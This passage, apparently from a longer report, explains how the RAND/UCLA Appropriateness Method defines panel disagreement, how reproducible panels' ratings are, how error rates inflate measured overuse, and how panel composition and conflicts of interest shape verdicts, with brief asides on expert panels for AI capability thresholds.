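RAND's researchers tried several definitions of disagreement. Under one of them, a panel disagreed if anyone chose 1 and anyone else chose 9, so one person could decide the result. If eight panellists rated bypass surgery between 7 and 9 for the heart patient, with at least one 9, and the ninth chose 1, the scenario became uncertain. Other definitions left out the highest and lowest ratings before checking for extremes.

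The researchers settled on what people now call the classic rule. A panel of nine disagrees if at least three members rate the scenario from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. Suppose they rate bypass surgery for the heart patient 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7 and only two ratings are in the lowest third, so surgery is appropriate. If the panellist who chose 5 chooses 3 instead, the median is still 7, but surgery is now uncertain because the panel disagrees, with three low ratings and five high ones.

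The requirement of three has a statistical basis. If 90% of all comparable experts would rate the scenario 4 or higher, a random nine of them would include at least two ratings below 4 about 23% of the time, but at least three only about 5% of the time. Two low ratings could easily occur by chance, while three suggest that a larger minority of experts would rate the scenario that low. The same reasoning applies at the top of the scale.

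The number of ratings needed at each extreme to register disagreement rises with panel size. Organisers of European panels agreed to require three for panels of 8 to 10, four for panels of 11 to 13, and five for panels of 14 to 16. *Development and 2025 re-evaluation of a Japanese quality indicator set*, a study of intensive care, also required five for its panel of 14. The rule is uneven because the number rises in steps. Three people are 38% of a panel of eight but 30% of a panel of ten, so the panel of ten can register disagreement more easily.

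For example, the 14 members of a European panel rated endoscopy for patients with unusual chest pain, a normal heart examination and a good response to treatment for acid reflux. Eight rated it from 1 to 3 and five rated it 7 or 8. The median was 3, which would have made endoscopy inappropriate, but the scenario was classified as uncertain because the panel disagreed.

Panels with an even number of members can also have a median that falls between two categories. If the two middle ratings are 6 and 7, for example, the median is 6.5. Most organisers assign such medians to the higher category, so 6.5 counts as appropriate and 3.5 as uncertain. *An international RAND/UCLA expert panel to determine the optimal diagnosis and management of burn inhalation injury* used these cut-offs. Fitch and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is biased towards calling procedures appropriate, and say that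 it favours doctors' autonomy. The alternative is to count both medians as uncertain.

Counting a median of 6.5 as "appropriate" is easy to defend in medicine, where that rating leaves the doctor and patient free to decide against the procedure. It is still a value judgement, and it can affect many scenarios when a panel is divided. Organisers of a panel on AI thresholds would have to decide before the rating began whether ties should favour more safeguards or fewer.

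Organisers also check the finished ratings for contradictions. It would be odd, for example, to rate surgery appropriate for a patient with a negative stress test but inappropriate for an otherwise identical patient with a positive one. The Spanish coronary panel met again to discuss 90 possible inconsistencies among its roughly 2,000 scenarios. Most were borderline, and changing one or two ratings would have moved them to another category. The panellists unanimously changed some of the classifications, nearly always towards appropriate. These changes may have been right, but they moved the results in the same direction as the tie-breaking rule.

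### A formula for panels of any size

Researchers at the Carlos III Health Institute in Madrid wanted a definition of disagreement that would work for panels of any size. They began with the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles, roughly the middle 40% of the ratings. If those ratings are far apart, the panel is divided.

They noticed that, to match the classic rule, the range had to be wider when the ratings were concentrated towards one end of the scale than when they were balanced around 5. They therefore adjusted the limit. Writing P30 and P70 for the two percentiles, a panel disagrees when

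P70 − P30 > 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance between 5 and the midpoint of P30 and P70).

A panel disagrees if its middle ratings are centered on 5 and span more than 2.35 points. If they are centered on 4, the limit rises to 2.35 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.85 points.

Fitch and colleagues give two examples from a panel of 12, using Microsoft Excel to calculate the percentiles. With the ratings sorted from lowest to highest, Excel's method places the 30th percentile three-tenths of the way from the fourth rating to the fifth, and the 70th seven-tenths of the way from the eighth to the ninth. In the second example, the eighth rating is 3 and the ninth is 7, so the 70th percentile is 3 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8.

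| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6, 6 and two of 7 or 8 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8 |
| Number in 1–3 and in 7–9 | 6 and 2 | 8 and 4 |
| Classic rule (at least 4 in each) | No disagreement | Disagreement |
| 30th and 70th percentiles | 2.3 and 6.0 | 2.3 and 5.8 |
| Range | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Midpoint and distance from 5 | 4.15 and 0.85 | 4.05 and 0.95 |
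| Limit | 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.85 = 3.63 | 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.95 = 3.78 |
| Percentile formula | Disagreement | No disagreement |
| Median | 4.5 | 3 |
| Verdict under the classic rule | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Verdict under the formula | Uncertain | Inappropriate |

In the first example, half the panel rated the procedure from 1 to 3 and the other half rated it 6 or higher. Four people in the higher group chose 6, which counts as a middle rating under the classic rule, so only two ratings counted as high. The formula has no boundary between 6 and 7, and the gap between the two halves is wide enough to count as disagreement.

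In the second example, eight of the twelve panelists thought the procedure inappropriate and four thought it appropriate. Four high ratings are the minimum for disagreement under the classic rule, so there would have been no disagreement if one of those four panelists had chosen 6. Under the formula, four high ratings are not quite enough to pull the 70th percentile far from the majority. If one panelist had chosen 7 instead of 3, splitting the panel seven to five, the range would have been 4.7 against a limit of 2.88, and the panel would have been in disagreement.

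The verdict changes only in the second example, because a median of 4.5 is rated uncertain whether or not the panel disagrees. The result also depends on how the software calculates percentiles. Some programs use the nearest rating instead of a point between two ratings. In the second example that would give percentiles of 2 and 7, a range of 5 and a limit of 3.1, so the panel would be classed as disagreeing after all. Organisers who use the formula should specify how percentiles are calculated as well as the limit.

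The choice of rule would also change the result for the heart patient in the illustration above. With ratings of 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, the panel disagrees under the classic rule, so surgery is rated uncertain. Under the other rule, the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles (4.2 and 7.6) is 3.4, below the limit of 3.7, and surgery is rated appropriate even though a third of the panel thinks its harms outweigh its benefits.

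In the researchers' tests, the two rules gave different answers for only 96 of 5,566 scenarios from six sets of data, or less than 2%. In 75 of these, the panel counted as disagreeing only under the formula, and in 21 only under the classic rule. Fitch and colleagues report that researchers who examined the conflicting cases thought the formula made more sense, though those researchers worked on appropriateness projects themselves. The Madrid group also chose the numbers 2.35 and 1.5 because they best reproduced the classic rule, so the close match is not independent evidence that either rule is right.

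Both rules can hide strong dissent by a minority. If nine members of a panel of 12 rate surgery 8 and the other three rate it 1, there is no disagreement under either rule, and surgery is classified as appropriate. The three may have noticed a serious danger that the others missed. Readers will learn of their dissent only if the organisers publish the full distribution of ratings, as the European endoscopy panel's organisers did.

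Some researchers now report a "disagreement index", which is the range divided by its limit, so 1 marks the boundary. It is about 1.02 in the first 12-person example and 0.93 in the second. Unlike a yes-or-no result, the index shows how close a panel came to the boundary. Researchers can also use both rules. *Relevance and Feasibility of a “Geriatric Delirium Pass” for Older Patients*, a study of confusion after surgery, reported the index for all 45 risk factors and used the classic rule to choose which to discuss further.

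### Rating what is necessary

A procedure is appropriate if a doctor may reasonably offer it. To find out which procedures a doctor must offer, organisers can add a third round, in which panellists rate only the scenarios they have already found appropriate. Researchers use the results to look for patients who went without care they needed.

A procedure is necessary if it is appropriate, not offering it would be improper care, it has a reasonable chance of helping, and the likely benefit is not small. A procedure can therefore be appropriate but not necessary if it has few risks and a low chance of success, or if it is almost certain to bring a minor benefit. If the panel finds bypass surgery appropriate for the heart patient, it must then consider whether it would be wrong for a doctor not to offer it, though the patient could still refuse.

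Panellists also rate necessity from 1 to 9. A median of 7 or more without disagreement classes the procedure as necessary, and any other result classes it as "appropriate but not necessary". Organisers usually send out the forms within a month of the meeting, while panellists still remember the discussion. For the European endoscopy panel, staff processed the appropriateness ratings overnight so members could rate necessity the next morning. A Swedish coronary panel rated necessity twice, once by post and again after a discussion.

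Fitch and colleagues warn that panellists can confuse necessity with appropriateness and rate necessity too high. The two are easy to confuse because they nearly coincide for some procedures. Almost every patient for whom bypass surgery is appropriate may also need it, whereas most appropriate endoscopies may be optional. If necessity ratings are too high, researchers who compare them with medical records will overestimate how many patients went without necessary care. Moderators therefore have to explain before the third round that "not necessary" means only that a doctor does not have to offer the procedure.

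## What happens when several panels rate the same cases

If RAND/UCLA panels that rate the same scenarios seldom reach the same verdicts, the results depend on who was invited. Coulter and colleagues say the first formal test of agreement between panels came in 1998, more than ten years after RAND developed the method.

In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested the method on coronary revascularisation and hysterectomy, an operation to remove the womb. For each procedure, three panels of nine experts rated the same scenarios independently of one another. The researchers chose the experts at random within categories from medical societies' nominees, so that each panel had a mix of specialities.

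Shekelle and colleagues turned each panel's final ratings into yes-or-no answers. To measure overuse, they asked whether the panel had rated the procedure inappropriate in a scenario. To measure underuse, which they did only for coronary revascularisation, they asked whether the panel had rated it necessary. Each question has three agreement rates, one for each pair of the three panels.

| Question | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three panels |
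|---|---|---|
| Is coronary revascularisation inappropriate? | 95%, 94% and 96% | 0.52 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 88%, 70% and 74% | 0.51 |
| Is coronary revascularisation necessary? | 93%, 92% and 92% | 0.83 |

The coronary panels agreed about inappropriate scenarios far more often than the hysterectomy panels did, yet the kappas for the two procedures are almost the same. The coronary panels agreed slightly less often about what was necessary than about what was inappropriate, but their kappa for necessity is much higher.

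### Agreement beyond chance

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two panels would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two panels each rate 5% of scenarios inappropriate and agree on 95% of scenarios. If they had assigned their ratings at random at those rates, both would have said "inappropriate" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of scenarios and "not inappropriate" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. They would have agreed on 90.5% of scenarios by chance, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47.

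On a list of 1,000 scenarios, each of these panels would flag 50 as inappropriate, but only 25 would be the same ones. Nearly all their agreement would come from the 925 scenarios that neither panel flagged. If dangerous AI models are rare, two panels rating them could likewise report 95% agreement even though half the models on each panel's danger list were missing from the other's.

Panels agree less often by chance when their verdicts are more evenly split. If two panels each flagged 36% of hysterectomy scenarios, they would be expected to agree on 54% by chance. If they actually agreed on 77%, the average of the three rates in the table, kappa would be 0.50. If two panels each called revascularisation necessary in 40% of scenarios and agreed on 92%, kappa would be 0.83. The shares of 36% and 40% are invented, but they show how agreement rates of 77% and 92% can produce the kappas in the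 table.

Whether 0.5 is good enough depends partly on the alternative. *The ambiguous relationship between practice variation and appropriateness of care* (Casparie, 1996) describes a review of studies in which doctors judged the quality of other doctors' care without written criteria. Twelve of the studies had enough data to analyse, and the reviewers reached a kappa of 0.4 in only two. The comparison is rough, because kappa depends on how common each verdict is and the reviewers had a different task, but it suggests that panels with fixed scenarios agree better than experts who read a file and form their own view. AI companies now judge their models in a way closer to the second method.

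### From scenarios to real patients

Shekelle and colleagues also applied each panel's criteria to people who had undergone the two procedures. The share of cases that counted as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, and the share that counted as necessary by 20%. The same doctors could therefore look twice as wasteful under one panel's criteria as under another's, although the members of both panels came from the same list of nominees.

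Panels can agree on most scenarios and still produce very different overall rates. If one panel flags 4% of the scenarios and another flags the same 4% plus a further 4%, they agree on 96% of the list, but the second panel flags twice as many. Patients are also spread unevenly across the scenarios, so a disagreement about one common scenario can change the overall rate more than disagreements about dozens of rare ones.

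*Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) is a replication study of ratings for cataract surgery, which removes a clouded lens from the eye. Three panels rated 2,894 scenarios. One panel consisted only of ophthalmologists, and the other two had members from several specialities. One of the mixed panels worked by post. The researchers then matched the charts of 1,020 patients to the scenarios. The patients were unevenly spread, all fitting into 259 scenarios, about 9% of the list.

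| Panel | Scenarios rated inappropriate | Patients' operations rated appropriate | Rated uncertain | Rated inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists only | 0.4% | 92% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Several specialities, met in person | 6.6% | 92% | 7% | 1.9% |
| Several specialities, by post | 7.3% | 70% | 26% | 3.5% |

The ophthalmologists and the mixed panel that met in person produced almost the same results for the actual patients, but the mixed panel rated about 16 times as many scenarios inappropriate across the whole list. The researchers suggest that the two panels may have matched on patients only because so few of those patients had inappropriate surgery. If overuse had been more common, the ophthalmologists might have missed much of it.

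The three panels' ratings of the scenarios had a weighted kappa of 0.53, which the researchers call moderate agreement. The weighting treats a disagreement between "appropriate" and "uncertain" as smaller than one between "appropriate" and "inappropriate".

### Postal panels and panels from different countries

The postal panel in the cataract study rated more than three times as many operations uncertain as either of the other panels, possibly because its members never met. In 2003, however, Washington and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they compared three panels that met in person with one that worked entirely by post, again on coronary revascularisation and hysterectomy. The kappas between the two methods were 0.57 for coronary overuse, 0.70 for hysterectomy overuse and 0.76 for coronary underuse. Washington and colleagues concluded that the postal process agreed with the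 in-person one about as well as in-person panels agree with one another.

The two methods led to opposite ratings, "inappropriate" under one and "appropriate" or "necessary" under the other, in none of the coronary cases and only 3 of the 636 hysterectomy cases. Nearly all the differences therefore involved the uncertain category, with one method placing a case just inside it and the other just outside. These disagreements are less alarming than reversals, but they still matter if a rule attaches consequences to one side of the boundary.

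Washington and colleagues wanted a cheaper process because the cost of collecting expert judgement is one reason clinical guidelines go out of date. AI companies release new models every few months, so a panel on capability thresholds would have to update its work more often than most medical panels do. The two studies leave some doubt about whether it could make those updates without meeting, since the cataract panel's results were much less decisive.

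Panels from different countries have disagreed more. Casparie collects several comparisons in which researchers applied two national panels' criteria to the same patients. In one group of US patients who had coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, 76% of the procedures were appropriate by a US panel's criteria and 51% by a Canadian panel's. The rates for bypass surgery were much closer, at 91% and 85%. A RAND researcher applied US and Swedish criteria to New York State patients who had bypass surgery or angioplasty, and found 93% of the procedures appropriate by the US criteria and 57% by the Swedish ones. These gaps reflect national differences in medical opinion as well as chance differences in who joined each panel, so they are less useful for measuring the method's own reliability than for predicting what might happen if several governments each convened a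 panel on the same AI threshold.

A panel can also disagree with ordinary practitioners. In a survey on angiography after a heart attack, Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) found that practising doctors agreed with an expert panel about most scenarios. Doctors in New York and those employed by health maintenance organisations thought the procedure less appropriate than other doctors did.

Organisers can build a replication into the original project. *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care*, a 2024 plan for an online study of young people with chronic conditions, calls for two panels to rate the same indicators so that the researchers can check whether the results replicate.

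### Raters who contradict themselves

Some disagreement between panels may come from individual members who rate carelessly or lose track of their earlier answers. Researchers can measure this within a single panel by checking whether each member's own ratings conflict. Hodgson, Brierley and colleagues (2005) did this in *The consistency of panelists' appropriateness ratings*, with nine doctors who rated chemotherapy plus radiation before or after surgery for rectal cancer.

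They paired scenarios that differed in only one feature, such as the stage of the tumour, so that one scenario in each pair should have scored at least as high as the other. For example, if a treatment is more worthwhile for a more advanced tumour, a doctor who gives it 7 for the less advanced tumour and 5 for the more advanced one has contradicted themselves.

The average share of pairs on which doctors contradicted themselves fell after the panel's discussion, from 5.62% to 2.25% for treatment before surgery but only from 1.47% to 1.24% for treatment after surgery. Individual doctors still varied widely in the final round, from 0.43% to 5.17% of the pairs about treatment before surgery, with no clear difference between specialities.

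Combining the ratings removed much of this noise. The panel's final ratings were inconsistent for 1.19% of the pairs about treatment before surgery and 0.77% of those about treatment after it. Only 0.43% and 0.11% of pairs, respectively, had inconsistencies large enough to put the scenarios in the wrong categories relative to each other.

The layout of the rating booklet also affected how consistent the ratings were. In the second round, paired scenarios on the same page produced no contradictions. Organisers can therefore prevent some errors by printing similar scenarios together, or by having software warn panellists when their answers conflict. This would reduce what Fitch and colleagues call "artifactual" disagreement, which comes from fatigue or misunderstanding, without affecting real differences of opinion.

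Murphy and colleagues could not tell whether repeated rounds, which bring a group's judgements closer together, also make its decision more accurate. They report limited evidence that judgements are less reliable for scenarios that rarely or never occur in practice. This is a particular concern for AI because many of the scenarios a threshold panel rates would describe attacks that nobody has carried out.

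Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) reviewed 37 studies of the method in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*. When raters repeated their own ratings, the kappas ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. When different panels rated the same cases, they ranged from 0.52 to 0.83. Since raters did not fully agree with their own earlier ratings, some of the disagreement between panels is probably ordinary inconsistency, which would remain even if every expert held the same views. The evidence on different panels covered only two procedures, bypass surgery and hysterectomy. Shekelle was one of the review's four authors. Lawson and colleagues concluded that the method is good enough for studying how rates of these procedures vary.

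### How errors distort measured overuse

In the early 1990s, US politicians were using the results of appropriateness studies to argue about the cost of health care. In October 1993, Mark Chassin, New York State's health commissioner and a former RAND researcher, testified that studies had found 14% of coronary bypasses, 20% of pacemakers and 16% of hysterectomies inappropriate (Senate Finance Committee, *Medical Practice Patterns and Appropriateness of Care*, 1994). He thought the country could improve quality by eliminating about 20% of its health care.

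Charles Phelps, an economist at the University of Rochester who testified at the same hearing, published a critique of such estimates in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year. As Casparie explains the argument, a panel's criteria have the same limitations as a diagnostic test. A test will wrongly identify some healthy people as sick, and if the disease is rare, these false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Similarly, if most operations are appropriate, criteria that sometimes classify an appropriate operation as inappropriate can make overuse look much more common than it is.

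Two numbers describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly inappropriate operations that the criteria flag. Specificity is the share of all other operations that they correctly leave alone. The measured rate of overuse is then

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

where prevalence is the true share of inappropriate operations. Suppose that prevalence is 5% and that sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The flagged share is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 14%, nearly three times the true rate. Out of 1,000 operations, the criteria would flag 140, and 95 of those would have been reasonable.

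Nobody knew the real error rates in 1993, so Phelps could show only that the published figures might be badly inflated. Hicks reached a similar conclusion in *Some observations on attempts to measure appropriateness of care* (1994), citing considerable uncertainty about what the measure means and how biased it is. Hicks thought researchers could resolve some of this uncertainty by stating the assumptions behind their criteria.

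### Estimates of the error rates

In *Sensitivity and specificity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method*, Shekelle (2001) estimated the method's error rates from replications in which three panels rated the same two procedures. Shekelle used maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the error rates that would make the observed verdicts most probable. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

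| Verdict | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary revascularisation is inappropriate | 68% (60–76%) | 99% (98–100%) |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 89% (85–94%) | 86% (83–89%) |
| Coronary revascularisation is necessary | 94% (92–95%) | 97% (96–98%) |

These estimates fit the earlier results. If 6% of coronary scenarios were truly inappropriate, two panels with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 99% would each rate about 5% of scenarios inappropriate. They would agree on about 96% of scenarios and have a kappa of 0.53, close to what the real panels achieved.

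Shekelle used the error rates to correct past estimates and found that researchers had overestimated the overuse of hysterectomy, as Phelps's argument would predict. They had underestimated the overuse of coronary revascularisation, because the criteria produced few false positives but missed about a third of the inappropriate cases. Their estimates of the underuse of revascularisation were accurate.

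The corrections can be large. Rearranging the formula gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the hysterectomy error rates applied to the study that Chassin cited, the measured 16% would imply a true rate of (0.16 + 0.86 − 1) / (0.89 + 0.86 − 1), or about 3%. If the coronary error rates applied to the 14% figure for bypass surgery, the true rate would be about 19%. Different panels wrote the criteria for those studies, so these numbers are only illustrations. The hysterectomy estimate is especially uncertain because, if specificity were 83%, the bottom of its confidence interval, the criteria would flag 17% of operations even if all of them were reasonable.

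A deeper problem with estimating accuracy from agreement is that the calculations usually assume the panels make mistakes independently. If all three panels shared a mistaken belief, perhaps because they had read the same flawed studies, they would agree, and the calculation would count their mistake as correct. Checking for shared mistakes requires outside evidence, such as later trials. Experts on AI risk may be particularly prone to shared mistakes, since many of them rely on the same small body of tests and reports.

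### Comparing groups and judging single cases

Shekelle and colleagues called the method "far from perfect". They thought its criteria could be useful for comparing levels of appropriate care between populations, but that nobody should use the criteria alone to direct an individual patient's care.

The error rates help explain why. Suppose that 5% of hysterectomies in one region and 15% in another are truly inappropriate. With the sensitivity and specificity that Shekelle estimated for hysterectomy, researchers would measure about 18% and 25%. Both figures are too high and the gap is too small, but the researchers would still correctly identify the region with more overuse. This works as long as the criteria have the same error rates in both regions.

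The verdict would be much less informative for a single patient in the first region, where about three-quarters of the operations the criteria flagged would have been reasonable. An insurer that refused to pay for any flagged operation would mostly be refusing to pay for good care.

AI companies mostly have to decide what to do with one new model, much as a doctor decides how to treat one patient. If a panel judged that the model had crossed a capability threshold, that would be a reason to look harder at the other evidence, but the judgment alone would be too weak to settle the matter. The same panel might be more useful for rating many models on the same scenarios over several years, because it could detect a rise in dangerous abilities even if it misjudged some models.

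## How panel composition changes the ratings

In the coronary and hysterectomy replications, every panel had a similar mix of specialities. Other researchers have varied the mix, usually by asking a single-speciality panel and a mixed panel to rate the same scenarios. Murphy and colleagues describe three such comparisons: Scott and Black on gallbladder removal (1991), Leape and colleagues on carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck (1992), and Coulter's team on spinal manipulation for low back pain (1995). In all three, the specialists approved their own procedure in more scenarios than the mixed panel did.

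| Procedure | Panel | Scenarios rated appropriate | Scenarios rated inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | Surgeons only | 29% | 27% |
| Gallbladder removal | Mixed | 13% | 50% |
| Carotid endarterectomy | Surgeons only | 24% | 61% |
| Carotid endarterectomy | Mixed | 14% | 70% |
| Spinal manipulation | Chiropractors only | 33% | 45% |
| Spinal manipulation | Mixed | 9% | 54% |

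*Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared two nine-member RAND panels, one of chiropractors and one of chiropractors and medical doctors. The chiropractors approved manipulation, their own treatment, more than three times as often as the mixed panel, but they still rejected it in more scenarios than they approved it.

The two carotid panels differed by 10 percentage points on scenarios and by much more on real patients. By the surgeons' criteria, 70% of the operations that patients had undergone were appropriate, compared with 38% by the mixed panel's criteria. The cataract panels rated the scenarios very differently, but their criteria gave almost identical results for real patients. The effect of a panel's make-up therefore depends on which scenarios real cases fall into, and organisers may not know that when they choose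 the members.

### Specialists inside a mixed panel

Kahan and colleagues looked for the same effect within five mixed panels, which had rated six procedures in total. They sorted the panelists into doctors who performed the procedure, doctors who treated related diseases, and primary care doctors. The percentages below, which Murphy and colleagues reproduce, are the shares of scenarios that each group rated appropriate.

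| Procedure | Performers | Related specialities | Primary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm surgery | 38% | 37% | 29% |
| Coronary angiography | 58% | 45% | 23% |
| Carotid endarterectomy | 34% | 16% | 14% |
| Cataract surgery | 53% | 54% | 40% |
| Coronary bypass surgery | 47% | 39% | 31% |
| Coronary angioplasty | 36% | 42% | 27% |

On average, performers rated procedures about one point higher than primary care doctors on the nine-point scale, which can be enough to change a verdict. Suppose every performer rates a scenario 7 and every primary care doctor rates it 6. A panel of five performers and four primary care doctors has a median of 7, so the procedure is rated appropriate. If a primary care doctor replaces one performer, the median falls to 6 and the procedure becomes uncertain, though neither panel's ratings would count as disagreement.

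Murphy and colleagues suggest that specialists may know the evidence about their own technique better, or may know too little about the alternatives. Money is another possible reason, but it does not fit the angioplasty result well. Heart surgeons perform bypass operations, which compete with angioplasty, yet they rated angioplasty appropriate more often than the cardiologists who perform it. The sample is also small, with only about a dozen primary care doctors across the five panels.

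Kahan and colleagues scored how far each panellist moved towards the group's first-round median after discussion, and primary care doctors moved the most. For angioplasty, their average score was 0.76, compared with 0.33 for doctors who perform the procedure. The primary care doctors may have learned from colleagues who knew more, or they may have deferred to them. Murphy and colleagues report that higher-status members have more influence in mixed-status groups, but we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the doctors deferred or learned.

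A panel's summary can also hide a split between specialities. In *Effect of panel composition on physician ratings of appropriateness* (1997), Herrin, Etchason and colleagues investigated why a mixed RAND panel and the vascular surgeons' professional societies had reached very different conclusions about abdominal aortic aneurysms (bulges in the body's main artery). The panel's vascular surgeons agreed with the societies' guidelines significantly more than its other members did, and Herrin and colleagues concluded that this division explained the conflict.

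The RAND/UCLA rules can miss a division between specialities. If three surgeons rate an operation 8 and six other doctors rate it 5, the median is 5 and nobody has rated it from 1 to 3. Under the classic rule this does not count as disagreement, and the operation is classed as uncertain. A reader would think the experts were unsure, when a third of them were confident. Organisers can prevent this by publishing each speciality's ratings separately.

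### An experiment on group make-up

A comparison of two panels cannot show whether a difference in their ratings comes from their specialities or their individual members. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, add that researchers have often treated each rating as an independent observation. One doctor who rates 1,000 scenarios provides much less information than 1,000 doctors would, so many published comparisons look more precise than they are.

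Rosalind Raine of University College London and colleagues dealt with both problems in a factorial experiment, which tests several features in every combination. They convened 16 groups in England with 177 participants, of whom 135 were general practitioners (GPs) and 42 were mental health professionals. Half the groups had only GPs, and the rest included both professions. Half the groups received a systematic review of the research. Half assumed the National Health Service's actual resources, and the others assumed ideal resources. Two groups tried each of the eight combinations. Another 169 people, in four groups, did the exercise entirely by post.

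Participants rated four treatments (cognitive behavioural therapy, behavioural therapy, brief psychodynamic therapy and antidepressants) for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. Some of the questionnaire's 64 scenarios mentioned details such as depression or a patient's belief that the illness had a physical cause.

The convened groups' verdicts matched the research evidence in only about half the scenarios the team compared. Groups made up entirely of GPs were more likely to match it than groups that included specialists. Groups were also more likely to match it if they had received the literature review or if the evidence fitted what clinicians already believed. The assumption about resources made no difference.

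Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005), in *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, found no significant difference in disagreement between mixed and GP-only groups, or between groups with and without the review. They measured disagreement as the average distance between members' ratings and their group's median. An organiser therefore cannot assume that a mixed panel will disagree more, or that a good evidence review will reduce disagreement.

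Carpenter and colleagues found that profession influenced individual ratings more than age or sex did. In their model, which adjusts for the group's median, GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, and behavioural therapy about 0.6 points lower. They rated the other two treatments about 0.3 points higher. GPs gave similar ratings in mixed groups and on their own.

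Discussion and feedback only partly narrowed these gaps. Other things being equal, participants moved about 0.3 points toward the group's median in the second round for every point that separated them from it in the first. Someone who started two points above the median would still end well above it.

The experiment is a limited guide to expert panels. The team invited random samples of clinicians, fewer than one in ten of whom took part, whereas most organisers choose people with recognised expertise. Carpenter and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to diseases with better understood causes. Still, the pattern for speciality fits the wider literature. The team notes, citing *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006), that people who provide a treatment tend to rate it more favourably, while studies of nationality show no consistent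 pattern.

### Patients on the panel

Doctors from different specialities share a medical training, and patients may differ from all of them. In a 1987 study that Murphy and colleagues describe, two groups of stroke patients and one group of clinicians each listed the situations in which a stroke patient most needs to communicate. The two patient groups' lists overlapped by 52%, but the clinicians' list overlapped with the patients' lists by only 37%. The difference is meaningful but modest, because even the two patient groups agreed on only about half the situations.

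*Patient Engagement and Multidisciplinary Involvement Has an Impact on Clinical Guideline Development* compares an American and a Canadian guideline on irritable bowel syndrome. Academic gastroenterologists made up the core of the American group, while the Canadian group also had input from psychiatry and a patient representative. The same methodologist gave both groups identical data. They met within a week of each other, and neither knew what the other had discussed. The researchers concluded that the broader membership affected the decisions. However, the remaining members were also different people from different countries, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the patient or the psychiatrists.

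Patients may also answer differently when they share a panel with professionals. In *The Impact of Panel Composition and Topic on Stakeholder Perspectives* (2022), RAND researchers found that patients were more likely to change their answers in mixed panels, while professionals were more likely to change theirs in professional-only panels. The effect varied with the topic. An organiser who wants to know what patients think would benefit from keeping their first-round answers or giving them a separate panel first.

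### Choosing the members

Fitch and colleagues tell organisers to match a panel to the way doctors make the decision in the country concerned. A Dutch panel on enlarged prostates included only urologists, because GPs in the Netherlands do not choose between the treatments. A Swiss panel on slipped discs had a large share of neurosurgeons because they perform many of the operations. This makes the panel realistic, but it also gives most of the seats to the doctors likely to rate the procedure highest.

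Organisers should ask for several nominations, from universities and individuals as well as medical societies, and review each candidate's curriculum vitae. They can also ask people who know the candidates whether they work well with colleagues, to identify those who are domineering or inflexible. They should not choose people because they live nearby or are cheap to transport. When many candidates are equally suitable, Fitch and colleagues suggest fixing the meeting dates and taking whoever can attend. This is roughly random, and it gives organisers less opportunity to pick people whose answers they can predict.

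Murphy and colleagues think the choice of individuals within a speciality probably matters little if the group is large enough. They recommend a uniform group for finding common ground and a varied one for exploring uncertainty. They warn that organisers who select their own acquaintances will appear biased, whatever the merits of those people.

Adding more experts of the same kind has limited value. Murphy and colleagues cite calculations by Hogarth, who assumed that each expert's judgement scatters around a true answer. If the experts agreed closely but were mostly far from the truth, a group gained nothing by growing beyond about five members. In some circumstances, adding a member who disagreed with the others improved the group more than adding one who was individually more accurate. These results are theoretical, but they give a reason other than fairness to vary a panel's membership.

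### Conflicts of interest in medical panels

Fitch and colleagues list the absence of conflicts of interest among their main criteria for panellists, but their advice on selection does not define a conflict or set a limit on payments. Surgeons who earn their living from an operation have an interest in it, yet most users of the method want the panel to include surgeons who perform it. In practice, organisers balance professional interests against one another and try to keep commercial interests out.

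Keeping doctors with industry ties off panels is difficult. Companies paid 57% of US doctors, and 74% of haematologists and oncologists, at least once from 2013 to 2022. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 12 studies and found that most guidelines had authors with industry ties. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* checked the 254 people who wrote 45 Danish guidelines and found that 135 (53%) had conflicts. Only one of the guidelines contained a disclosure statement.

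Researchers know less about how far these interests change recommendations. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues combined studies of guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Documents whose authors had financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour the drug or device, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.44. If 50 of 100 documents by authors without conflicts were favourable, about 63 of 100 by authors with conflicts would be. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* reports the same estimate for guidelines alone, but the interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so the data are compatible with no effect.

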